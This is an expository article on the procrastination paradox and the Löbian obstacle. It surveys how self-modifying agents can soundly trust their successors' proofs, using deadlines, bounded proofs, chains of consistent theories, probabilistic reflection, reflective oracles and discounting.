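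The form of the goal matters more than the number of successors. An endless line of agents succeeds if its goal has a deadline, but a line of 1,000 fails if its goal is a press "at some time". Knowing the last day helps because it turns "at some time" into "by day 999", which is a deadline.

### Choosing a deadline

Deadlines are easy to add to many ordinary tasks. An operator can ask an agent to hand back control within a day of a request, rather than eventually. The agent then cannot prove that delaying past that day is safe.

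A deadline only helps if it comes soon enough to be useful. By Hibbard's figures, a trillion years contains fewer than 10⁶³ of the shortest possible time steps. If a designer set the deadline at 10⁶³ steps, the agents would never prove a false promise to press. But they could all wait until the last of those steps, and the patients would be no better off.

When nobody knows how long a task should take, any deadline may be too early or too late. If it is too early, the agent cannot prove that any plan will meet it and must take its default action. If it is too late, the agent may wait for most of the time allowed. Wording the goal as "before the machine stops" avoids choosing a date, but an agent that might stop today cannot prove that it will finish anything that takes until tomorrow. For example, if fifty agents in turn have to work on a hospital, agent 0 cannot prove that the hospital will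 be finished before the machine stops.

It helps if the agents know some minimum remaining time. Suppose they know the battery will last at least through day 100. Agents 0 to 99 can then prove that their successor will run. That successor will either press or have a trustworthy proof that another agent will press in time, so agents 0 to 99 wait. Agent 100 might be the last, so it presses. The fifty agents could likewise finish the hospital if agent 0 can also prove that each will do its part.

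Another way to make a task urgent is to give less weight to results that come later, an approach that a later section covers.

### When waiting forever breaks no rule

The agents in the button story fail because waiting forever is worse than their default, which is to press. But the designer chooses the default. Fallenstein and Soares note that designers may be unable to write a default that solves the world's most pressing problems, and suggest that they could start with "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

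With that default, an agent that never presses earns 0, the same as the default, so it follows its rule of doing at least as well. Unlike the agents in the button story, it doesn't need a false theorem to justify waiting. An agent that reasons in ordinary ZFC could also wait forever, because it can easily prove that waiting does as well as the default, which is also to do nothing.

The same happens if the goal is "the button is pressed, or nothing is disturbed". A line of agents that always waits disturbs nothing, so it achieves this goal. Designers may want such a goal because it lets an agent give up safely when it can't find a good plan, but then changing the agents' logic won't get the button pressed. So if a system puts off a job forever, its reasoning may still be sound.

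Fallenstein and Soares explain the roles of the proof check and the suggester with a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wants an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The proof check is what makes the AI almost certainly not destructive. Whether it is probably beneficial depends on the suggester, which has to propose something better than doing nothing.

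A designer might instead require each action to be strictly better than the default. If the default is to press and a press is worth 1 on any day, waiting cannot be worth more than 1. A consistent theory that fixes the best value at 1 cannot prove that waiting is worth more, so agent 0 presses.

The failure returns if the reward grows a little with each day of delay. Suppose pressing earns 1/2 on day 0, 2/3 on day 1, 3/4 on day 2 and so on. Agent *i* can argue in T–i that its successor will either press, which earns more than pressing today, or have a proof that waiting earns even more. The soundness schema implies that such a proof is correct, so waiting is strictly better than pressing in either case. Every agent therefore waits and they earn 0, although agent 0 could have earned 1/2 by pressing.

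Fallenstein and Soares also found that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine runs into trouble when it must prove that a change is strictly better than its default of carrying on with its current program. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory might let it accept the best possible plan. It therefore cannot rule out that carrying on is already optimal, so it never proves that any change is an improvement.

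### Trusting only short proofs

Physical agents also have limited memory, so a successor can find only proofs that fit within its memory and running time. The soundness schema that causes the trouble covers proofs of every length. A parent might need only the weaker principle that if the successor's theory proves φ *in at most n symbols*, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem allows a theory *T* to prove, for any particular φ and *n*, that if φ has a proof in *T* of at most *n* symbols, then φ holds. If such a proof exists, *T* proves φ, and the implication follows. If none exists, *T* can prove that by checking every text of up to *n* symbols, and the implication again follows. This check is infeasible in practice, because even with an alphabet of two symbols there are more than 10⁹⁰ texts of 300 symbols.

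Logicians have mostly studied the case in which φ is "0 = 1". A *finite consistency statement* says that no proof of *n* symbols or fewer in a theory *T* derives a contradiction. Pavel Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reviews results on the length of proofs of such statements. In 1979 Friedman showed that the shortest proof in *T* has at least *n*^ε symbols, where ε is positive and depends on *T*. He also asked whether *T* has a proof whose length is at most a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and Pudlák later found that many theories do, including PA and ZF.

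The short proofs rely on a definition of truth that covers only formulas up to a given complexity. A proof of *n* symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so *T* can show that each line of such a proof is true. The last line therefore cannot be "0 = 1".

Friedman's lower bound adapts Gödel's argument, using the sentence "*T* has no proof of this sentence with *n* symbols or fewer". If such a proof existed, it could be checked in *T*, which would refute the sentence and make *T* inconsistent. So if *T* is consistent, the sentence is true and every proof of it is longer than *n* symbols. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes*, a paper from April 2026, calls this the "bounded-proof analogue of the Gödel sentence". *T* can derive this sentence from a finite consistency statement in a few steps, so that statement also has only long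 proofs.

The bounds are much closer together for a theory that has finitely many axioms, can code sequences of objects, and has proof rules that allow naming an object once its existence is proved. The shortest proof then has between *n*/(log *n*)² and *n* symbols, up to constant factors, so the parent has to write almost as many symbols as there are in the longest proof it will trust.

### Who can afford this kind of trust

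The cost depends on how the successor's theory compares with the parent's.

If the parent's theory proves that the successor's theory is consistent, the parent only has to put a particular *n* into that theorem. Pudlák notes that this takes about log *n* symbols. An agent on the ladder of sound theories can do this, but it will run out of theories.

If the parent and successor use the same theory, the finite consistency proof gets longer as *n* grows, as described above. But that single proof covers every text of up to *n* symbols that the successor might write. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes an agent that has to check its assistant's proofs line by line even though it knows what the result will be. A finite consistency proof could spare it some of this work.

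If the successor's theory is stronger, the proofs may be too long to be feasible. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) considers a theory *T* that has to prove that *T* plus the axiom "*T* is consistent" has no proof of a contradiction of length *n* or less. The only known proofs amount to a brute-force search, and their length is exponential in *n*. Pudlák conjectures that *T* has no polynomial-length proofs of these statements, a conjecture that *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) also records. Proving the conjecture would be extremely difficult, because it would imply P ≠ NP. However, Pavel Hrubeš found that for many theories one can add a true Π1 sentence that the theory does not prove, and the original theory still has polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about the stronger one.

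*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a character called Ulphia, who doubts that statements about all numbers mean anything and only wants to know whether searching for a contradiction in PA is pointless. A physical agent is in much the same position. If conjectures like Pudlák's are correct and Ulphia accepts only a system weaker than PA, any proof she sees will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she may still have reason to keep searching.

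Even a short finite consistency proof is somewhat useful. Suppose a successor proves, in a million symbols, that no disaster ever happens, but one happens at step *k*. A record of the first *k* steps would contradict the successor's proof. If each step takes 1,000 symbols to record, and the parent knows that the theory has no contradiction of up to a billion symbols, the parent can rule out a disaster in roughly the first million steps. It can't rule out later disasters this way, because the record would be too long. Full consistency would rule out a disaster at every step, but the finite version is almost enough for a goal with a deadline of a million steps.

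The difficulty gets worse when successors keep improving. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent. Such versions would presumably use much longer proofs. If the limit on proof length doubles with each rewrite, a limit of one million symbols becomes about 10¹⁵ after 30 rewrites. Where the bound of *n*/(log *n*)² applies, a parent cannot vouch for a successor whose proofs are much longer than any it can write, so successors can only improve in small steps.

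The first agent also can't easily verify every later agent in the line. Pudlák shows that if one theory has polynomial-length proofs of a second theory's finite consistency statements, and the second has them for a third, then the first has them for the third. But the increases in proof length compound. If each link squared the length, ten links would turn *n* into *n* to the power 1,024.

### Proving that a proof exists

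An agent might avoid writing long proofs by proving only that they exist. Weaver points out that the proof of a statement *A* could be astronomically long even when a short argument shows that it exists. An agent that acts only on a proof of *A* could not use the short argument, so Weaver suggests letting it also accept a proof of "*A* is provable". This handles the simple cases, but Weaver shows that others remain. For example, an agent may prove that each instance of a general claim is provable and still be unable to prove the general claim.

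The change is dangerous for an agent whose theory is unsound. Suppose an agent reasons in T–0 and treats "ZF proves *A*" as if it were a proof of *A*. T–0 proves that ZF is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so the agent would accept every statement *A*, including false ones about its own safety. The ZF "proof" it relies on would have a nonstandard length, so nobody could write it down.

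A length limit helps in this case. "ZF proves *A* in at most a million symbols" is a bounded claim, so T–0 proves it only if it is true. An agent that always requires a stated limit can use the shortcut and avoid this failure.

### Löb's theorem for bounded proofs

Each finite consistency statement covers only one limit on proof length. A designer who expects successors to search for ever longer proofs would prefer one argument that covers every limit. Critch showed that a form of Löb's theorem applies to such arguments.

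Let *p*(*k*) be a claim about the number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be a limit on proof length that a computer can calculate from *k*. Suppose that a theory *S*, such as PA, proves the general statement

for every *k*, if *S* proves *p*(*k*) in at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*).

By Critch's theorem, if *f* grows fast enough, *S* proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* greater than some number *k̂*. So the parent can have this general trust only in claims it can already prove for all large *k*.

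If *S* has a proof of *m* characters, it can prove in *E*(*m*) characters that this proof exists. The growth condition requires *f*(*k*) to eventually exceed any constant multiple of *E*(*c* lg *k*), for every constant *c*, where lg *k* is roughly the number of binary digits in *k*. Critch expects *E*(*m*) to be roughly proportional to *m* for practical theorem provers, so *f* only has to grow faster than lg *k*. The function (lg *k*)² grows fast enough, and for *k* = 10¹⁰⁰ it limits proofs to about 110,000 characters.

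The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths:

1. Choose a limit *g*(*k*) that grows faster than lg *k* but leaves *E*(*g*(*k*)) well below *f*(*k*). Diagonalization gives a claim ψ(*k*) that *S* proves equivalent to "if *S* proves ψ(*k*) in at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)".
2. Reason in *S*, and suppose that ψ(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters. Then *S* can also prove, in *E*(*g*(*k*)) characters, that this proof exists. Putting the two together gives a proof of *p*(*k*) that is shorter than *f*(*k*) when *k* is large. By the general statement, *p*(*k*) is true.
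3. So if ψ(*k*) has a short proof, *p*(*k*) is true. That is just what ψ(*k*) says, so *S* has a single proof of ψ(*k*) for all large *k*.
4. To apply this proof to one particular *k*, *S* only has to write in the number, which adds about lg *k* characters. When *k* is large enough, the result fits within *g*(*k*). So ψ(*k*) does have a short proof, and by step 2 *p*(*k*) is true.

The growth condition ensures there is room to write in the number and check the result. The theorem doesn't cover limits that grow more slowly, but these barely leave room to write *k* down, so they would be of little use to an agent that needs long proofs. The theorem also gives no value for *k̂*, which might be larger than any limit a real machine would use, so it does not settle what happens at a particular practical limit.

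Critch's result and Pudlák's are compatible. A theory can justify trust in its own proofs up to any given length, but the justification gets longer as that length increases. No single proof in the theory covers every length, except for claims the theory can prove anyway.

### The button with a search limit

Critch's main example has two programs that can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Both programs cooperate when *k* is large, even though each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first. The theorem applies because a short enough proof of *p*(*k*), the statement that both cooperate, would make *p*(*k*) true.

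In the button case, by contrast, an agent waits if it finds a proof that somebody presses the button, and presses if it doesn't. Suppose every agent reasons in PA, and let *p*(*k*) be the statement that somebody presses when all the agents have a search limit of *k* characters. They all run the same search for a proof of *p*(*k*), so either all of them wait or all of them press. If they found a proof, nobody would press and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, they find no proof, and agent 0 presses on day 0.

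Critch's theorem implies that PA cannot prove the general trust statement for this *p*(*k*). If it could, there would be one fixed proof that *p*(*k*) holds for all large *k*. For a large enough *k*, the agents would find that proof and wait, so *p*(*k*) would be false. As with the original Löbian obstacle, the button gets pressed because the trust statement is unprovable.

A search limit helps much less with the guarded chain, because each T–i has a short argument for waiting. If the limit grows with the number of digits in *i*, nobody ever presses the button, as in the original story.

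If the limit on proof length stays fixed, some agent eventually presses the button, because a proof about agent *i* has to mention the number *i*. With a limit of a million characters and numbers written in binary, an agent beyond generation 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ cannot write down the claim it would need to prove. The agents' theorem that somebody will press the button is therefore true. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰, and an agent that rewrote itself at every Planck time for a trillion years would not reach generation 10⁶³. To force a press within a useful time, the designer would have to set the limit so low that the agents could barely prove anything about their successors.

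## What it costs to trust successors without the defect

The guarded chain gives an agent an endless line of successors, but it also proves a false theorem. If a sound design could do the same work without serious drawbacks, designers would have no reason to accept the false theorem, and nobody would need to settle how much harm it does. Sound designs exist, but each one limits what a parent may trust its successor about, and how much that limit matters depends on the agent's goal.

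### Trusting only that the successor is consistent

Fallenstein and Christiano built the simplest substitute at MIRI's workshop of December 2013. Call its theories F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. As Fallenstein defines them, each Fₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

if ψ(*n*), then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The guard ψ(*n*) is now the claim that *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The agent at generation *n* verifies this for the single number *n*, drops the guard, and knows that its successor's theory is consistent.

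If ZFC is consistent, so are all these theories. The argument is nearly the same as for T–0, except that the steps up from PA add consistency statements instead of soundness schemas.

Each Fₙ is sound because it adds only one axiom to PA, and that axiom is true because Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. For F₀, this requires only the consistency of F₁, which the argument about ZFC already established. In the guarded chain, by contrast, the axioms of T–0 are true only if every theorem of T–1 is true, which depends on T–2, and so on without end.

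The designer doesn't need ZFC. Fallenstein remarks that the guard can refer to F₀ itself, so that ψ(*n*) becomes "*n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in F₀". If F₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to PA plus a finite stack of consistency statements, and that theory would be inconsistent too. Anyone who believes that all such theories are consistent can therefore trust the chain.

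Logicians already knew that chains of this kind were possible. Łełyk and Walsh credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with a program that lists sound extensions of PA, each proving the next consistent. This answered a question posed by the logician Gaifman.

The proof that T–0 refutes "every *n* satisfies ψ" breaks down for F₀ at its first step, which infers that some number fails ψ from a proof of this in the next theory. The conclusion is a Σ1 claim, and a parent that knows only that the next theory is consistent cannot draw it. Adding "ZFC is consistent" to F₀ leaves it sound, whereas the matching addition makes T–0 inconsistent.

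An agent that uses F₀ also has a more accurate view of its own future. An agent in T–0 proves the false statement that its line of successors will end. F₀ is sound, so it cannot prove this. PA cannot prove that the line goes on forever, since by a Löbian argument F₀ would then be inconsistent. But an agent that accepts "ZFC is consistent" as an extra axiom can prove that the line goes on forever, because every guard then holds.

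### What consistency does not cover

Consistent theories that contain PA prove no false Π1 claims, so each Fₙ can justify trusting Fₙ₊₁ on a goal such as "do not destroy the world". A designer with such a goal has no reason to use T–0.

For the goal "press the button eventually", the parent needs a different principle, which is that if F₁ proves that somebody presses, then somebody presses. Consistency isn't enough to establish this, because for all the parent knows, the successor reasons in a theory like *P*, which is consistent but proves a false Σ1 claim.

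This restriction removes the procrastination paradox. If the agents in the button story reason in F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, they can't use the short argument for waiting, because it relies on trusting a Σ1 theorem of the next agent. Since their theories are sound, one of them presses the button.

An agent without the defect is at a disadvantage when it cannot do the job itself. Suppose only a machine that a later generation will design can press the button, and nobody knows how long the design will take. If the successor were a simple timer, the parent could prove from its code that it will press tomorrow. But the successor will choose its actions by finding proofs that don't exist yet, so the parent cannot prove that building it leads to a press, and takes its default action instead. An agent in T–0 would build the successor, which might finish the job or put it off forever.

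A parent can still trust a successor's proof that the button will be pressed by a specific step. For any particular *N*, "the button is pressed by step *N*" is a bounded claim, so if F₁ proves it, it is true, and F₀ can prove this for all *N* at once. The parent can therefore approve a successor that must include a deadline in every such proof, and the successor can choose the deadline when it knows more about the job. If a plan gets the button pressed, some deadline is correct, and a long enough calculation will prove it. But that calculation may amount to simulating the whole plan in advance.

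Each agent can also prove slightly less than its predecessor. Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem Fₙ₊₁ cannot prove this about itself. The loss is small by the usual measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal. Fallenstein observes that this ordinal never rises along the chain and cannot fall forever, so it eventually stays constant. Fallenstein also conjectures that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA, ε₀.

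### An unknown number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a sound design, due to Fallenstein, in which parent and successor share one theory. The theory is PA with an extra symbol, κ, for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. Its trust axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. The agent's goal is that the world is safe for the next κ steps. Suppose the agent can prove that the coming step is safe, and that its successor will act only on a proof that the κ steps after that are safe. By the trust axiom, the successor's proof guarantees κ − 1 safe steps, which makes κ with the coming step included. Every generation can repeat this argument without losing an axiom.

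The theory is sound because its axioms are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the trust axioms require nothing, so every theorem is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, they require only that the theorems are true for κ = 0, and so on for larger values. A proof of safety for κ steps therefore covers every number of steps, so the world stays safe forever.

The agent cannot draw this conclusion itself. For all it can prove, κ is 5, so it treats its future as having an unknown finite length. It cannot justify a project that uses resources today and brings a benefit only in ten days. If its goal is a press within κ steps, it presses at once, like the agents who don't know when their machine will stop. The designer cannot assure it of at least one more step by adding the axiom "κ is greater than 0". For any φ that doesn't mention κ, the trust axioms would then be the theory's own soundness schema, and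 by Löb's theorem the theory would be inconsistent.

### How far sound trust can reach

In a chain of theories, sound trust in successors can extend beyond Π1 claims to Σ1 claims, but not to Σ2 claims if a program has to list the theories. The way logicians build such a chain shows what the extra trust requires.

Łełyk and Walsh measure trust by *n-consistency*. A theory is *n*-consistent if it is compatible with every true Πₙ claim. The *n* counts alternations of "every" and "some", so "every request gets an answer" is a Π₂ claim. "From some point on, the reactor stays cool" is a Σ₂ claim because it starts with "some" instead of "every". For theories with basic arithmetic, 0-consistency is plain consistency.

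Equivalently, a theory is *n*-consistent exactly when it proves no false Σₙ claim. If it proved one, it would contradict that claim's negation, which is a true Πₙ claim. An *n*-consistent theory also proves no false Πₙ₊₁ claim. If it did, it would prove every instance of that claim, and at least one instance is a false Σₙ claim. So an agent that knows its successor's theory is 1-consistent can trust its proofs of both "somebody presses the button" and "every request gets an answer".

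Łełyk and Walsh's chain of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent, resembles the F chain. Call its theories G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on. Each Gₙ is PA, plus the axiom "Gₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent" if a guard holds at *n*. The guard now refers to a stronger theory, *W*, which asserts that stacking 1-consistency statements on PA to any finite height gives a 1-consistent theory. The guard holds at *n* if every Σ1 claim that *W* proves by a proof numbered *n* or lower is true.

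Łełyk and Walsh prove that every Gₙ is 1-consistent if *W* is. Each added axiom is therefore true, and since PA is sound, so is every theory in the chain. An endless chain of trust in Σ1 claims therefore doesn't require any theory in it to prove something false.

Avoiding the defect requires a guard that can take a very long time to check. In the F chain, generation *n* decodes a single number. In the G chain, it has to confirm a list of claims that some number has a certain property, and the direct way to confirm each one is to search for the number. Every search ends, because the Σ1 theorems of *W* are true. But *W* might have a short proof that a program halts even if the program would run for longer than the universe will last. An agent whose guard covers that proof must run the program to the end, or find a shorter proof that it halts, before it may trust its successor. As *n* grows,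 the time for these searches outgrows every function that *W* can prove a computer always finishes calculating.

The button gets pressed because these checks are so long that some agent runs out of search time before it can justify waiting. But soundness doesn't limit how long this takes, so patients who need the medicine may die before the button is pressed.

Pakhomov and Walsh had earlier constructed a 1-consistent chain that is unsound. Its theories extend elementary arithmetic, and each proves that a fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 claim. The fragment is sound, so only a nonstandard number could code that proof. An agent in this chain believes a falsehood at nonstandard depth, much as an agent in T–0 does, but everything it proves of the form "somebody presses" or "every request gets an answer" is true. The defect in T–0 is harmful because "ZF is inconsistent" is a Σ1 claim, the simplest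 kind that a consistent theory can get wrong. A falsehood higher in the arithmetical hierarchy affects only more complicated goals.

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of theories A₀, A₁, A₂, … in which A₀ is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent.

1. Consider the claim that every theory from A₁ on proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a Π2 claim, since it states that for every theory in the list there is a proof.
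2. The claim is true, and A₀ is 2-consistent, so A₀ is compatible with it.
3. A₀ also proves that A₁ is 2-consistent. So A₀ together with the claim is a consistent theory, and it proves that the list starting at A₁ is itself a chain of the required kind.
4. All of this needs only elementary arithmetic. So elementary arithmetic plus "such a chain exists" proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. No such chain exists.

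The argument fails for 1-consistent theories at step 2, because they need only be compatible with true Π1 claims.

Łełyk and Walsh used definable chains that no program can list to answer a question from the logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov about how complicated a definition has to be to get past this limit. If the formula picks out, for each *n*, a program that lists the axioms of the *n*th theory, then a Π2 formula can define a 2-consistent chain, but no Σ2 formula can. If the formula instead directly defines which sentences are axioms of the *n*th theory, a Π1 formula is enough.

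| Trust in the successor's proofs | A goal the parent can hand over | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 claims | The world is never destroyed | Promises need a date |
| All claims, with κ reduced by one | The world is safe for κ steps | No credit for what lies beyond the steps known to remain |
| Σ1 and Π2 claims | Every request gets an answer | Checks grow beyond the reach of any machine |
| Σ2 and Π3 claims | From some point on, the reactor stays cool | No program can list the theories |
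| All claims (the guarded chain) | Any goal, but with no guarantee of success | A false Σ1 theorem |

### Is a chain useful if its first theory contains the rest?

One objection to any chain that a program can list, sound or unsound, is that the first theory already proves everything the later ones prove. If T–1 proves φ, then T–0 proves that such a proof exists and, by the soundness schema, proves φ. The same holds for F₀ and F₁, because the only axiom F₁ adds to PA is a Π1 claim, which F₀ can trust. On this view, an agent gains nothing by moving to T–1 or F₁ instead of using the first theory throughout.

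T–0 contains T–1 even if the theories are unsound, though some have doubted the collapse on the ground that it might not. Any particular proof in T–1 is a finite text, and PA can verify it whether or not its conclusion is true.

Defenders of the chains accept the containment but deny that it makes the later theories useless. If an agent should never use a theory when a stronger one is available, it should not use F₀ either, because F₀ plus "F₀ is consistent" is stronger. The same rule would exclude PA and every other sound theory, since each has a stronger sound extension. The later theories are useful because an agent that reasons in F₀ can approve a successor that reasons in F₁ but not one that reasons in F₀.

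The defenders have the stronger argument here, since the designer's problem was always to find a theory that the parent can vouch for. But the objection does point to a real loss, because the successor gives up F₀'s theorem that F₁ is consistent. The parent cannot fix this by giving the successor that theorem as an extra axiom, because F₁ plus "F₁ is consistent" proves exactly what F₀ proves. The successor would then be using its parent's theory, which the parent was unable to approve.

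## Deferral without proofs: probabilities and learned values

An agent does not need proofs to rely on its own later judgement. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes trust in a smarter successor as a problem that can arise when an agent learns over time, makes one large improvement to itself or builds a powerful tool. If the procrastination paradox comes only from formal proof, a designer can avoid it by using probabilities or learned estimates instead. Researchers have run the button test on several such designs, and most can still wait forever unless late results count for less.

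### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the idea, presents it as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle. Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. It obeys the laws of probability, and it satisfies a *reflection principle* for every φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

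if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

So a system that gives φ a probability of 70% is certain that this probability lies between 69% and 71%, and within any narrower range around 70%, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 70%. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no language can define its own truth.

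The slack matters for self-referential sentences. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the reflection principle would make the system certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. P(G) must therefore be 1, and the system is certain of G even though G is false. Its beliefs are still consistent. It is also certain that P(G) is above 0.99, 0.999, and every other fraction less than 1. According to its beliefs, P(G) falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, so the error can again be detected only with nonstandard numbers.

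Now let agent *i* press the button exactly when P(Later(*i*)) is less than 1, where Later(*i*) is the claim that some agent after agent *i* presses. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the system fails this kind of test, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it does so "in almost the same form" as proof-based agents. The following short version is a reconstruction:

1. Suppose P(Later(*i*)) is less than 1 for some *i*. A press after agent *i* + 1 is also a press after agent *i*, so P(Later(*i* + 1)) is less than 1 too.
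2. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P(Later(*i* + 1)) is less than 1.
3. That is the condition under which agent *i* + 1 presses. The system is therefore certain that agent *i* + 1 presses, and so certain of Later(*i*), which contradicts the first step.

So P(Later(*i*)) is 1 for every *i*, and nobody presses. Nobody presses under a looser rule either. If each agent waits whenever the probability of a later press is at least 0.99, the same three steps show that this probability never drops below 0.99.

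Nothing in this argument uses Löb's theorem. A design can therefore get past the Löbian obstacle and still fail the button test.

The reflection principle above is true of the system, but the system does not use it as a premise. A designer might want the system to believe an internal version of the principle, so that it can reason about its own reliability. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a system satisfying the principle from outside cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence together with the internal version. One repair would be to weaken the internal version. In the discussion below the post, a participant who was trying to break Fallenstein's proof proposed adding a margin of error. Another participant thought Christiano had ruled this out for small margins if one statement has to cover all sentences, but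 did not remember the details. Someone also suggested letting the margin vary from sentence to sentence, but nobody had a rule for choosing it.

### The button with a reflective oracle

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who worked with Christiano and Fallenstein on these systems, found a simpler version of the failure. It uses a *reflective oracle*, which takes a program and a fraction *p*. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p* and no if the probability is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The program may consult the same oracle.

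The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

Taylor's construction has two programs for each day. Aᵢ is agent *i*'s choice. Bᵢ is meant to indicate whether agent *i* or any later agent presses, so it outputs 1 if agent *i* presses or if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1. Agent *i* must press if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability less than 1. Otherwise it may press or not.

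Bᵢ uses the oracle to draw a result with the right probability, because if it ran Bᵢ₊₁, which ran Bᵢ₊₂, and so on, the computation might never stop. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2 and tosses a coin. On heads it outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. On tails it asks the same question about 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and tosses again. In effect it reads off the binary digits of the probability, and on average it stops after two rounds.

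Let bᵢ be the probability that Bᵢ outputs 1. If some bᵢ were less than 1, then bᵢ₊₁ would be too, because Bᵢ outputs 1 whenever its draw from Bᵢ₊₁ is 1. Agent *i* would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every consistent assignment gives probability 1 to "someone presses at step *i* or later", for every *i*.

Once every bᵢ is 1, no agent has to press. The oracle's rules allow all the agents to press, each to press with probability 1/2, or none to press. They also allow the agents to press with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The chance that any agent presses is then at most 1/2, although B₀ outputs 1 every time.

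The oracle is right about the programs in all these cases, but B₀ no longer measures what it was built to measure. Its definition defers to B₁, whose definition defers to B₂, and so on, and no program in the sequence has to find a press. The short proof in the guarded chain forces waiting, but a reflective oracle only permits it, so a designer could still hope for a rule that picks out the assignments in which somebody presses.

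### Making late actions count for little

Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to goals that are *continuous* in their actions, meaning that sufficiently late actions can change the utility only slightly. The goal "the button is pressed at some time" is not continuous, because one press after a million days of waiting still changes the utility from 0 to 1. Fallenstein hoped to prove that agents using a reflective oracle choose well when their goals are continuous, and Taylor thought such a proof was probably possible.

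The simplest way to get a continuous goal is *discounting*, which multiplies the value of a result by a factor γ, below 1, for each day of delay. If γ is 0.99 in the oracle example, a press tomorrow counts for 99% of a press today. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99, so every agent must press and the bad assignments disappear. The calculation is the same as for a machine with a 1% chance of stopping for good each day, and discounting works for much the same reason as the goal "somebody presses before the machine stops".

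Discounting also helps agents that do use proofs, because it can turn the comparison with the default into a Π1 claim, as the utility that halves with each step of delay did earlier. Fallenstein and Soares add up utility over future steps, where each step's utility lies between 0 and 1 and is multiplied by a weight, and the weights γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … have a finite total. If the weights, their total and the utilities are computable, the Π1 claim is that for every pair of cut-off points, the action's discounted utility up to the first, plus the most it could gain afterwards, is at least the default's discounted utility up to the second.

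For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each step has utility 1 if the button has been pressed by then. Pressing at once, the default, yields 3/4 in the first two steps. Waiting yields nothing at the first step and at most 1/2 afterwards, so a short calculation refutes the claim that waiting is as good, and even an agent in T–0 would press. Agents in the sound F chain can also trust their successors' proofs of such claims.

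Two kinds of goal cause difficulty. In the first, rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them. If the reward for pressing grows by 2% a day and γ is 0.99, each day of waiting multiplies its present value by 1.0098, and the agent never presses. The utilities of Fallenstein and Soares cannot keep growing this fast because they never exceed 1. The rewards in the earlier example, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, also stay below 1. With γ at 0.99, the agent waits for eight days, is indifferent on day 8 and presses on day 9 at the latest.

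The other difficulty is that people may care about the distant future. Taylor asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a civilisation that ends after 1,000 years has about 99.996% of the value of one that never ends. A designer who finds this unacceptable can move γ closer to 1, but then each day's delay loses less value, so smaller mistakes can make waiting look attractive.

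### Learned estimates of value

These mistakes matter most in learned systems, which often choose by an estimate of how much reward each situation will lead to. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, a common method adjusts the estimate for one situation towards the estimate for the next. For the button, let Vᵢ be the value of reaching day *i* with the button unpressed. Pressing now earns 1 and waiting earns nothing that day, so

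Vᵢ = max(1, γ·Vᵢ₊₁),

where every value lies between 0 and 1.

With γ = 1, the only solution is V = 1 on every day. Pressing earns 1 and waiting leads to a situation worth 1, so the options are tied. An agent that always waits is consistent with the equation every day but earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the solution is still V = 1, but waiting is worth only 0.99, so the agent presses.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage described this gap in their 1960s mathematical study of gambling. They showed that in problems without discounting, a strategy can choose an apparently best option at every step and still fail to earn the value those options seemed to offer. The strategy is optimal only if the value that still seems available at late stages also matches what the strategy actually earns.

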